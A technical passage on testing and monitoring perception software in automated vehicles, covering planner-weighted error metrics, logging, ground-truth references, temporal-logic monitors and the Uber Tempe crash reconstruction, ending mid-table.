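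The requirements also have to be achievable. In the radar example, fast-moving targets are easy to separate from the background, so a failure to detect them points to a fault that engineers should be able to fix. Engineers can detect more slow-moving targets by lowering the detection threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. A stationary target may be indistinguishable from its background whatever they do. The same trade-off between missed targets and false alarms applies to a car, so the requirements need to limit false detections of pedestrians as well as missed ones. Otherwise, software that reports pedestrians everywhere could meet the 17-metre criterion.

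Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine's world model need not resemble a person's, which also affects the criterion. The information that helps a person most in a task is generally not what matters most to a machine doing the same task, and entries that the system never uses in a decision have no operational value. A system might, for instance, mark patches of ground that something occupies or may soon occupy, without keeping a list of pedestrians. If the class row of the table is read literally, this system would fail it. The tester could instead check whether the system marked the right patch and allowed for that patch to move into the road at walking pace.

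### Errors in class

Some classification errors matter far less than others. If the software classifies a van as a truck, the planner will probably respond in much the same way, since both are large vehicles that keep to lanes. Classifying a pedestrian as a post is more serious, even if the position is exact, because the class determines the motion forecast. The software will forecast that the pedestrian will stay at the kerb, and the planner may pass close by at full speed.

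*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes a method by Salay and colleagues for measuring the severity of perception errors. The method estimates the worst harm that could result from the action the planner would choose given the software's report, and does the same for the action it would choose given ground truth. The difference is the error's "incurred severity." For example, the software might classify a pedestrian as a cyclist. The incurred severity is likely to be positive if the planner is less cautious around cyclists, and zero if it treats the two alike. The danger of a misclassification therefore depends on the car's planner.

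### Metrics that weight errors by their effect on driving

Conventional detection scores do not make this distinction. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course, as Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*.

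Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to let a planner do the weighting. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given a map and the objects around it. The network outputs a probability for each small square of ground at each future moment. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and measure how far the two predictions differ. The result is the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

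PKL = Σ_Δ Σ_x p(x | true objects) ln [ p(x | true objects) / p(x | detected objects) ].

Here x is a possible position of the car, and each p(x) refers to a time Δ ahead. A perfect detector scores 0, and larger values mean that the detector's errors change the predicted driving more.

In a simplified case, the planner considers one future moment and two positions for the car, waiting before a crossing or on it. Given the true objects, the planner assigns these positions probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities become 20% and 80%, and the PKL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the car is at a red light, the probabilities might be 99% and 1% with the pedestrian and 98% and 2% without. The same detection error then gives a PKL of about 0.003.

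Philion and colleagues asked online workers to judge which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL disagreed with the standard score for their dataset. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, so the result is moderate evidence that PKL matches human judgement. It provides little evidence about whether PKL predicts accidents.

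PKL has the weakness that it relies on one planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, point out that a bad score could result from a weak planner, since a better one might cope with the same errors. Pham Cong and Luong measured how much the choice of planner matters. They used PKL to pick the fifth of frames in which high-resolution detection should help most. Judged by PKL's own planner, this selection captured 87% of the benefit of the best possible selection, but judged by a simple braking controller, it captured only 24%. Random selection captured 12% in both cases. A tester who uses a planner-based metric should therefore compute it with the planner that will drive the car.

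Ivanovic and Pavone avoid running a planner. They learn from human driving a cost function c, which scores how undesirable a situation is for the car, and calculate how strongly the cost responds to each road user's position. They then weight the ordinary error for each road user a by that sensitivity:

weighted error = (1/N) Σ_a f(a, |∇c|) × error_a.

N is the number of road users, ∇c is the gradient of the cost, and f turns the gradient into a weight. One test compared two equally inaccurate forecasts of an approaching vehicle. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the car's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away.

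They also tighten the position tolerance for sensitive objects by dividing it by one plus the sensitivity, so a tolerance of 2 metres becomes 1 metre for an object with a sensitivity of 1. The tolerances in a perception criterion could vary in the same way, but the gradient describes only small changes around the current situation and may be inaccurate for large errors.

Kaul and colleagues use only the physics of braking. For each missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and take the highest value reached while the software was missing it. For a stationary object at distance R, the required braking is

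a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

The pedestrian whom the software missed until 12 metres gets a score of 100 / (2 × 7), or 7.1 m/s². This is well above the 5 m/s² the car had available and falls in the paper's most severe category. The pedestrian's step back onto the kerb doesn't lower the score, which is taken at the worst moment of the miss. For phantoms, the paper adds up the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and accounted for 7.2 m/s.

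### Errors that the current plan hides

PKL would probably also flag the run with the 12-metre confirmation. When the car was 15 metres from the pedestrian, a planner with the pedestrian in its input would have braked, and one without would have driven on. The pedestrian's later retreat changed the outcome of the run but not this difference between the plans.

Philion and colleagues' metric, PKL, gives little or no penalty to a detector error when the planner would do the same thing without it. The errors it ranked least dangerous included several phantom pedestrians, reported while the car waited at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues argue that these errors were irrelevant to waiting, but acknowledge that a robotaxi, for example, needs to detect people on the pavement accurately. A detector that invents people at a red light may also invent them on an open road. If a tester counts only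 errors that change the current plan, the other errors appear in neither the behaviour nor the perception score, so the score is no longer an independent check.

A large share of perception errors can leave the score unchanged. In Pham Cong and Luong's main test, switching to high-resolution detection changed the braking controller's score in only 273 of 3,376 frames. The two versions may have detected the same objects in some of the other frames, but any differences there did not affect the score.

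Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, address part of this problem by examining how the planner compares its options. Their metric, TIP, takes the action a* that is best given the true scene and measures how far the error reduces its lead over each alternative a:

TIP = min_a { [EU_q(a*) − EU_q(a)] − [EU_p(a*) − EU_p(a)] }.

EU is the expected utility of an action, p is the true scene and q is the perceived one. In the paper's example, a car can drive on or brake hard, and a traffic cone stands safely to one side. Driving on is worth 0 and braking −5, so driving on is better by 5. If the software places the cone in front of the car, the value of driving on falls to −10, which is worse than braking by 5. The TIP is then −10, and the car stops needlessly. A smaller error might lower the value of driving on only to −4. The TIP would then be −4, but the car would still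 drive on, so its behaviour would not reveal the error.

On real driving data, Li and Yang found many scenes in which PKL was almost zero and TIP was not. They also showed ten drivers 258 pairs of scenes, chosen because TIP and another metric disagreed about which error was worse. The drivers agreed with TIP over PKL in 61% of cases, a modest preference. TIP still does not penalize an error that leaves the planner's comparison unchanged.

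TIP can also understate an error once it is too late to act. Li and Yang simulated a car at 14 m/s that needed about 30 metres to stop, and removed a stationary obstacle from its perceived scene at various distances. The miss at 30 metres received the worst TIP score, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the obstacle even if the software had detected it. This is a reasonable way to value a single detection, but for a whole run the tester should use the worst score during the approach, since a car that first detects an obstacle at 20 metres has already missed it at 30.

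To catch errors that the current plan hides completely, the tester has to consider what else the system might have done. The review describes a proposal by Salay and colleagues to compare all the actions that formal safety rules would permit given the software's report with all those they would permit given ground truth. If the rules would permit an action given the report but not given ground truth, the perception error creates a risk, whichever action the planner chose. Suppose the software reports a pedestrian at the kerb as a post, and the car happens to slow down for a bend. If the rules permit full speed past a post but not past a pedestrian, the error counts as a risk even though the car slowed down.

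Testers must also consider what other road users might do, but they can easily include too much. Kaul and colleagues score an error only if the car and the object could collide within five seconds, given limits on how hard each can accelerate. This check ignores lanes and road edges, and it kept 98% of the missed objects. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical score were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check that uses a single predicted path for each vehicle kept only 2%, but it can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would make possible. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth examining but consider them unsuitable for certifying safety.

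In a staged test, the tester can decide by hand before the run what the system must perceive. A parked car on the far side of a barrier needs no criterion, but a person standing on the pavement needs one even if the test car is waiting at a red light and will stay there whatever its software detects.

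## Recording what the system perceived

To apply a perception criterion for the person on the pavement, the tester needs a record of what the software reported while the car waited at the red light. The first decision is where in the system to take this record from.

### Observation points

A staged system can be observed at several points between the sensors and the cabin. The table lists these points in order for a car approaching a pedestrian.

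| Observation point | What a recording can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Whether the sensors captured the pedestrian at all | What the software made of the data |
| Detections | Whether the detector found a pedestrian in a given frame, where, and with what confidence | Whether the detection survived later filtering |
| Tracked objects | Whether the software followed the same pedestrian from frame to frame, and at what speed | Whether the track reached the planner in time |
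| World model | The whole description on offer to the planner, including the road and the car's own position | Which entries the planner used |
| Object the planner says it is yielding to | The planner's own label for its reason to brake | Whether the car would have braked anyway |
| Driver's display | What a safety driver could have learned from the screen | What the planner received |

The software can correct an error between two of these points, as when tracking bridges a gap in detection, or introduce one, as when a filter removes a correct detection. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) connected object detectors to separate planners and passed on only the detections that scored above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.45 would appear in the detector's output but not in the planner's input, so a tester who logged only the detector's output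 would credit the system with perceiving the pedestrian.

The most important thing to record is the planner's actual input. Each message should be recorded as the planner received it, because what the perception software sent may have arrived late or not at all. At 10 m/s, a planner working from a message that is 0.3 seconds old places the car 3 metres from its true position.

A tester who can read this input can usually replace it too. *Beyond the Benchmark* gave two planners the true objects within the cameras' view instead of the detected ones. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, completed 89.7% of the test events without causing a collision or failing in another way, such as leaving the road. The learned planner, Diffusion Planner, did so in 56.8%. Its input was already correct in the events it failed, so better detection would probably not have helped it there.

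The earlier observation points help testers find which part of perception to repair. Sparrow and colleagues want testers to record both the sensor outputs that enter perception and the changes in the world model that follow. If the camera images clearly show a pedestrian but the detections don't include one, the detector is at fault. If the detections include the pedestrian but the planner's input doesn't, the fault is in the tracking or filtering. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* concentrates on the interface between perception and planning and treats everything before it as a black box. Testers can judge perception from that interface, but they need the earlier recordings to repair it.

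If a planner slows for both a bend and a pedestrian, it may log only the one that requires the lower speed, so a missing yielding label doesn't prove that it ignored the pedestrian. The driver's display is even weaker evidence, because its designers may smooth the motion of objects or leave out distant ones to keep the screen readable. However, it is the easiest source for an outsider to film, and it becomes important when a safety driver has to decide whether to take over.

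### Logging without disturbing the test

The logging rate must be high enough to test the criterion. The example in the previous section allowed no gap in detection longer than 0.2 seconds. A logger that samples the world model twice a second can miss a gap of 0.4 seconds, so it is safer to log every message the planner receives.

The perception record and the measurements of the real scene also need a common clock. If the two clocks differ by 30 milliseconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s appears to misplace a stationary pedestrian by 0.3 metres. Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026), in *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors*, describe a test car whose cameras and lidar ran at 10 Hz and whose radars ran at about 18 Hz. They put all the data on one clock by using hardware timestamps and triggers and correcting for delays in the car's data connections.

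Each report needs at least two timestamps, one for when the sensor captured the scene and one for when the planner received the result. If processing takes 0.15 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 1.5 metres in that time, so a report that was exactly right at capture is 1.5 metres out on arrival unless the software corrects for the delay. The tester can use the first timestamp to judge the detector's accuracy and the second to judge how accurate the report was when it reached the planner.

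Storage limits what a team can keep. The General Motors car that Fadaie describes has sixteen cameras. If each recorded ten uncompressed two-megapixel colour images a second, together they would produce about 3.5 terabytes an hour. A list of 100 objects at 100 bytes each, written ten times a second, takes up about 0.4 gigabytes an hour. Berthold and colleagues saved space by storing lidar and radar data as the original network packets, which other researchers can decode in their own way.

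An accidental pass often involves no notable event, such as hard braking or a collision. Teams that save raw data only around such events, apart from what the law requires, would therefore delete the data needed to find these passes. Also keeping the raw data from a random sample of uneventful runs avoids this problem and takes only modest extra storage.

Logging can also change the behaviour under test. If it competes with the driving software for processor time and delays braking by 50 milliseconds, a car at 10 m/s travels half a metre farther before it slows. Logging may also make the detector skip frames, so that the tracker confirms a pedestrian later. A separate recording computer reduces the interference, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that space, weight and power can restrict the instruments on military systems. A small drone has little spare room, weight allowance or power.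 The tester should run the same scenes with logging on and off and compare the processing delays and the points at which the car brakes.

Finally, the log has to identify the software, including the trained network, the sensor calibration, the map and the settings. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a set of photorealistic simulations of near-collisions, shows how much one setting can matter. It tested UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, with and without a step that moves the planned path away from space the model expects other road users to occupy. UniAD hit a stationary obstacle in 34.8% of runs with this step and in 87.8% without it, although the trained network was the same.

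Engineers can run new perception software on sensor data recorded from old scenes. The review describes this as the normal way to test perception offline, and cites an industry white paper that requires teams to validate the hardware and software used for such replays. A replay doesn't replace the original log, because if the software or its timing has changed, the output may differ from what the system reported during the test.

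### Measuring what was really there

The review distinguishes ground truth, which describes the scene perfectly, from a reference, which is a measurement by something better than the system under test. Outside a simulator, testers have only a reference, and each way of obtaining one has its own errors.

In a simulator, measurement errors come mostly from inconsistent conventions, such as measuring from the car's rear axle in one file and from its centre in another. A more serious problem is that the simulated sensor data may not resemble real data closely enough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator's conditions are too mild to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when a failure in simulation doesn't occur in reality.

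A review covered 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which 105 dealt with perception. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both detection accuracy and driving behaviour, and reporting both still doesn't show which differences would change a test's result. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated camera images with real ones using structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical images. Pure simulation scored 0.21, and mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual content, scored 0.93. That is a large difference in appearance, but only some of it may affect a detector's output.

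A more direct check is to run the detector on a real recording and on a simulated copy of it. *NeuroNCAP* did this with two end-to-end models. UniAD's detection score fell only from 0.490 on real images to 0.489 on simulated ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The simulated images were realistic enough for UniAD but less so for VAD, so a team has to repeat the check for its own system. The comparison left out pedestrians because the simulator couldn't render them.

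On a test track, the usual reference is satellite positioning with corrections from a nearby ground station, combined with motion sensors. Berthold and colleagues fitted such units to their test car and to seven target vehicles. The manufacturer states that each unit is accurate to 1 centimetre in position and 0.03 degrees in angle under perfect conditions. When the tester calculates the position of one vehicle relative to another, the result includes both errors from each vehicle's unit. At a distance of 50 metres, an error of 0.03 degrees in the test car's heading shifts the target's calculated position sideways by 2.6 centimetres.

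The unit measures its own position, but the tester needs the outline of the vehicle around it. Berthold and colleagues made a three-dimensional scan of every vehicle so that they could work out its outline from the unit's position. The equipment can also affect what the sensors detect. The test car's sensors could detect the roof racks that Berthold and colleagues used, and according to the review, a pedestrian who wears a positioning unit as a backpack will look different to the system under test. Artificial weather raises a similar problem. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) checks rain machines by comparing the drops and their effect on lidar with data from real rain.

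Satellite positioning is less accurate near buildings. *CU-Multi* (2025), which describes a dataset recorded with ground robots, reports this problem and also that two fixes a second were too few. If a vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², drawing a straight line between fixes half a second apart can misplace it by 16 centimetres, compared with less than a tenth of a millimetre at 100 fixes a second. *Aerial-ground Cross-modal Localization* (2025) reports errors of 0.03 to 0.23 metres at check points for reference trajectories from Wuhan, Hong Kong and California. If the recorded positions of two vehicles were each wrong by 0.15 metres in opposite directions, the distance between them would be wrong by 0.3 metres.

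Testers can measure how far to trust a reference positioning system. *Odyssey* (2025) compared repeated drives, checked absolute positions in a city and measured drift without a satellite signal. Errors generally stayed within twice the reported standard deviation, even during long signal outages. A reference that reliably estimates its own error is more useful than one that is slightly more accurate on average but fails without warning.

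On public roads, most other road users carry no positioning unit. According to the review, the most common solution is for people to label the objects in the test car's own sensor data, often with help from software that uses data from both before and after each moment. This works well for testing the detector but doesn't independently check the sensors. If a dirty lens hides a pedestrian from the only camera facing that way, the labeller won't see the pedestrian either.

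Extra sensors on the car can help, although according to the review, self-driving cars often already carry the best sensors available. Another option is to count an object as real if most of the car's sensor systems detect it. This is cheap enough for a whole fleet, but the reference will omit any pedestrian they all miss.

Objects hide one another less when seen from above, though trees and bridges still block the view. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) used drone video to check roadside radar and extracted 5,278 vehicle trajectories. The accuracy of these trajectories depends mainly on how well the software steadies the video and converts pixels into ground positions. A learned detector found the vehicles in the video, so this reference can miss vehicles too.

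A reference is less independent than it looks if it shares sensors with the system under test. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on locating vehicles in road tunnels, warns that a reference built partly from the cameras under evaluation can hide errors common to both. The *CU-Multi* reference relies partly on lidar to fill the gaps between satellite fixes, so it would be a weaker check on perception software that used the same lidar.

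Reference errors also matter more as perception improves. If the perception software and the reference each independently miss one object in 1,000, about half of their disagreements come from errors in the reference. People therefore have to examine the disagreements before counting them as perception errors.

### Matching reports to real objects

To compare a perception record with the reference, the tester has to decide which report belongs to which object. The review describes two common rules. One accepts a match if the centres of the reported and real objects are within a set distance, such as 2 metres. The other draws a box around each and requires enough overlap, often 50%, where

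overlap = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes.

When there are several objects, an algorithm matches real objects to reported ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. An unmatched real object counts as missed, and an unmatched report counts as a phantom.

A small error in the reference can change whether an object counts as detected. Suppose a pedestrian, seen from above, fills a box 0.6 metres square, and the software reports a box of the right size 0.15 metres too far to the left. The overlap is 0.45/0.75, or 60%, so the pedestrian counts as detected. If the reference places the pedestrian 0.3 metres too far to the right, the boxes are 0.45 metres apart and the overlap falls to 0.15/1.05, or 14%. The same report then counts as both a missed pedestrian and a phantom. For a car 4.5 metres long, the same 0.45-metre offset along its length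 would still leave an overlap of 82%.

The 2-metre rule would accept the report in both cases, but it would also accept one that placed the pedestrian 1.8 metres from their true position, perhaps on the pavement instead of in the road. *NeuroNCAP* used a similarly lenient rule, accepting any overlap or a distance under 2 metres, to separate ordinary inaccuracy from failures caused by its artificial images. Its high detection rates therefore show that the models detected the other vehicle, but not that they located it accurately enough for driving.

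A tester can use a lenient rule to pair each perceived object with one in the reference, then check its position separately. If the tolerance is 0.5 metres, as set in the previous section, and the reference may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, a measured error of 0.2 metres or less certainly passes and one above 0.8 metres certainly fails. For errors in between, the tester needs a better measurement.

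A tracker can report every position correctly and still confuse people's identities. Suppose two pedestrians pass each other at the kerb, one stepping into the road and the other leaving it, and the tracker swaps their track numbers. The software may then expect the person entering the road to walk away from it. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* warns that matching by geometry alone can conceal such swaps, so the tester also has to check that each real person keeps the same track number.

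The tester must also decide which real objects to include in the reference. Drone footage may show a child behind a van, where no sensor on the car could have detected them. The child should stay in the reference, marked with the times when each sensor had a clear view, so that the tester can apply the time limit from the previous section.

### When the object list is a side output

An end-to-end model that also outputs a list of objects typically turns camera images into internal features, which one branch uses to produce the list and another uses to produce the path. The list is easy to log and compare with a reference. But in models like those Seyam and colleagues tested, the path branch uses the features, not the list, so a pedestrian can appear on the list without affecting the path.

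*NeuroNCAP* tested this with a simple planner that drove straight at constant speed and braked only if the model's own list contained an object within 2 metres to either side of its path and less than two seconds ahead. Using UniAD's list, this planner hit the stationary obstacle in 9.6% of runs, compared with 87.8% for UniAD's own path without the corrective step. Using VAD's list, it did so in 6.0%, compared with 96.2%. The lists contained the information needed to stop, but the models mostly drove on. In the frontal and side scenarios, the simple planner crashed every time, so the comparison is of little use for judging how the models used their lists there.

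Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced UniAD's planner with conventional ones that used UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and map of the drivable area. In a different simulator, UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best conventional planner completed the route in 31 of those. Look attributes these 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. That is probably right for most of them, but the two planners took different paths, so the cameras recorded different images and the detections may have differed too.

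An experiment by Seyam and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. They retrained only the driving branches of two models, using 50 dangerous scenes for each alongside ordinary driving data, and left the perception part unchanged. The collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. Given the same images, each model would list the same objects before and after retraining, so the two versions could not be distinguished from a log of those objects, even though they drove very differently.

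The driving branch does use what the model detects, at least to some extent. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined SparseDrive, which keeps a separate internal feature for each detected object. They replaced one object's feature with a neutral value, reran the planning and measured how far the path moved. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as those that couldn't. In some frames, however, an irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. The method determines relevance from the model's own detections, so it can't test the effect of a pedestrian the model missed.

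The influence of a side output also varies between models. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports an earlier finding from the ParaDrive model that planning depends more on some modules than on others and that developers can remove certain modules without making the driving worse. If a model drives just as well without its detection branch, a correct list from that branch is poor evidence that the model used the pedestrian's position to choose its path.

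For an end-to-end model, the log should label the object list as a side output. The tester should also save the features that enter the driving branch, or enough sensor data and software to recompute them, because later work with probes depends on them. If the model has a corrective step like UniAD's, the log should also include the path before and after that step and the prediction of occupied space that the step reads. Otherwise, a tester may credit the learned planner with avoiding a pedestrian when the corrective step moved the path.

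## Checking the perception record automatically

A three-hour drive logged ten times a second produces 108,000 lists of objects, too many for a person to read. Testers therefore write rules and have a program apply them to every frame. The program uses some rules to compare the record with ground truth and others to detect contradictions within the record.

### Checks with ground truth

If the tester has a reference, the program can match reported objects to real ones and apply the perception criterion frame by frame. Events such as "the pedestrian enters the road" also need a time tolerance, and the verdict can depend heavily on it.

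*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) measures such timing errors for software that recognises roadworks. Each error is the time at which the software reported a change, such as entering the work zone, minus the true time of that change. The median error in activating the advisory was 1.3 seconds, and a few very large errors raised the mean to 2.7 seconds. With a tolerance of one second either way, the software caught 43% of the true changes, and only 19% of the changes it reported matched a true one. Some of this reflects disagreement about where a work zone begins. The moment a pedestrian steps off a kerb is easier to identify, so the tester can set a smaller tolerance.

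### Checks without ground truth

Most driving has no reference to check the perception record against, but a correct record shouldn't show objects doing things that real objects can't do. The table lists some rules based on this, along with harmless reasons a correct record might still break them.

| Rule | Error that can break it | Harmless reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An object doesn't vanish and reappear | The detector misses a pedestrian for a few frames | The pedestrian walks behind a parked van |
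| An object keeps its class | The software alternates between "pedestrian" and "post" | A cyclist gets off and walks |
| An object doesn't move impossibly fast | The tracker swaps two people | The software corrects a poor first estimate of distance |
| Sensors agree | The camera software misses a car that the lidar software found | Something blocks the camera's view but not the lidar's |

The limits come from physics. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian who moves 1.5 metres between frames would have to run at 15 m/s, faster than any sprinter. The frame rate also determines which rules are usable. At two frames a second, an object can enter and leave the view between frames, so a brief appearance is weak evidence of a perception error.

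### Rules in temporal logic

A program can't check a rule as vague as "an object keeps its class". Temporal logic makes such rules exact with operators such as "always", "until" and "in the previous frame". Engineers have long used it to check signals such as speed. It normally handles only a fixed number of signals, but the number of objects in a perception record changes from frame to frame.

Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues developed in 2018, adds the phrases "for every object" and "there is an object". Its rules can refer to an object's identity, class and confidence, and to the time since an earlier frame. Later extensions added spatial relations, such as how much two bounding boxes overlap.

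Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a monitor that checks rules of this kind while the system is running. They connected it to an object detector and a tracker in the driving simulator CARLA, using scenes such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road. One of their rules, in slightly simplified notation, is

∀a: [P(a) > 0.8 ∧ a is away from the image edges] ⇒ previous frame: ∃b: [b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7],

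where P is the detector's confidence. In words: for every object in the current frame, if the detector's confidence is above 0.8 and the object is not near the edge of the image, then the same object must have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The condition about edges prevents alarms for objects that are just entering the camera's view.

This rule checks earlier frames, so if a pedestrian disappears from the record for three frames, the alarm comes when the pedestrian reappears. If the software never detects them again, there is no alarm. The rule also produces a false alarm when someone steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image. A tester would need to add a rule that checks later frames and an exception for objects that were hidden.

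Another PerceMon rule requires at least 30% of an object's box to overlap with its box in the previous frame, which catches sudden jumps. With ten objects in view, each rule took at most about 0.6 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for live use. But the consistency rule took almost 40 times as long with ten objects as with five, so a team would have to time it again for a crowded street.

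*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a more expressive logic for checking recordings after a drive. Testers can use it to require, for example, that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. The researchers also applied their rules to the labels in public driving datasets and found inconsistencies. Testers can check their own reference data in the same way before using it to judge the software.

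### Model assertions

Programmers can also write such rules as functions in ordinary code. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call these functions model assertions. Each takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is. All the assertions they tested took 60 lines of code or fewer.

For each assertion, Kang and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen alarms by hand to see whether the model had really made an error. The model was wrong in all 50 cases where three vehicle boxes overlapped heavily, in 98% where camera and lidar disagreed, in 96% where an object flickered out and back, and in 88% where an object appeared only briefly. The flicker and brief-appearance figures come from traffic-camera video. They couldn't use those two assertions on their driving dataset, which had only two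 frames a second.

These percentages measure only how many of the alarms were correct, so a rule could score 100% and still miss most of a detector's mistakes. Even with 50 correct alarms out of 50, the true share of false alarms could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. More usefully for testers, the assertions caught errors in which the detector's confidence was around the 94th percentile, which a tester who reviewed only low-confidence detections would have missed.

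The same rules can correct a detector's training data, for example by filling in a car that vanished for one frame. On the traffic video, retraining with such corrections raised the detector's accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. However, a detector trained to satisfy a rule will break it less often, even if some of its errors have become consistent instead of being corrected. The number of alarms is then a poorer measure of its accuracy. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring accuracy separately.

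### Newer monitors

Several recent monitors check for other kinds of agreement. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) alters each image in several ways, runs the detector on every version and measures how well the resulting boxes overlap. This resembles metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. In controlled experiments, the score, which needs no ground truth, reached over 90% agreement with measures that do.

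*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) uses a physical model of radar to judge how well an object predicted by the software would explain the sensor's measurements. A phantom car should explain them poorly, even if the software reports it consistently.

Both methods need a detection to work on. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and therefore no confidence value to check. *TRIM* instead looks for signs of missed objects in the network's internal activations over several frames. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, apply temporal logic to a learned numerical summary of the sensor data instead of a list of objects, though they tested it on robot manipulation, not driving.

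A second sensor can reveal a missed object if it detects the object independently. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), radar locates a possible obstacle and the camera software checks only whether something is there. The car braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat, but also in all three without one. A car that always braked would have produced the same results, so they are weak evidence that the camera check worked. The better evidence is that the check on its own recognised 99.4% of obstacles and that, in ordinary driving, the car braked only for real obstacles. It braked in 29 of 33 ordinary driving sessions, and in the other four no obstacle was close enough to require braking.

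### Thirty frames of a log

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing the road in full view. The log records what the planner received over three seconds, at ten frames a second.

| Frames | Report about the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | "Unknown" |
| 4–12 | "Pedestrian" |
| 13–14 | Missed |
| 15–17 | "Unknown" |
| 18–24 | "Pedestrian" |
| 25 | Missed |
| 26–30 | "Pedestrian" |

The label is correct in 21 frames, "unknown" in six and missing in three. The car stops in time, so it meets the behavioural criterion.

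Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example requirement that the tester could apply. The software must assign a class to a new object within one second, and the class must not change until the object disappears. This log can satisfy that requirement. The pedestrian gets a class in frame 4 and keeps it until disappearing in frame 13. If the software treats the pedestrian as a new object in frame 15, it has another second to assign a class, and does so in frame 18.

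Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a less strict version of the rule, which works better here. It requires the correct class in at least four out of five frames. The tester applies it to every run of five consecutive frames after the first second, from frames 11–15 to frames 26–30. The first six of these 16 runs break the rule. Frames 13–17 contain no correct label at all, so the planner had no pedestrian in its input for half a second, in which time a car at 10 m/s would travel 5 metres. The single miss in frame 25 does not break the rule.

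The run therefore passes the behaviour check but fails the perception check. The next table shows how a tester might treat each combination of results and gives invented counts for 200 runs.

| Behaviour | Perception rule | Runs | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 150 | Accept as evidence of steady perception, then test whether the car acted on it |
| Pass | Fail | 40 | Treat as a possible accidental pass and rerun with less room for error |
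| Fail | Pass | 4 | Examine planning, then look for perception errors the rule doesn't cover |
| Fail | Fail | 6 | Check whether the perception error came before the wrong action |

The car passes 95% of these runs on behaviour alone, but it passes both checks in only 75%. The software broke the rule in 46 runs and the car still behaved acceptably in 40 of them, so circumstances or later stages masked about 87% of the errors that this rule can detect.

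The 30-frame log can also help the tester judge whether the car acted on its perception. If the car was braking in frame 12, eased off during frames 13–17 and braked again from frame 18, the label probably affected its speed. If it braked evenly throughout, the tester needs a counterfactual test to find out why.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had reported about her.

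| Seconds before impact | Reported class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
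| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

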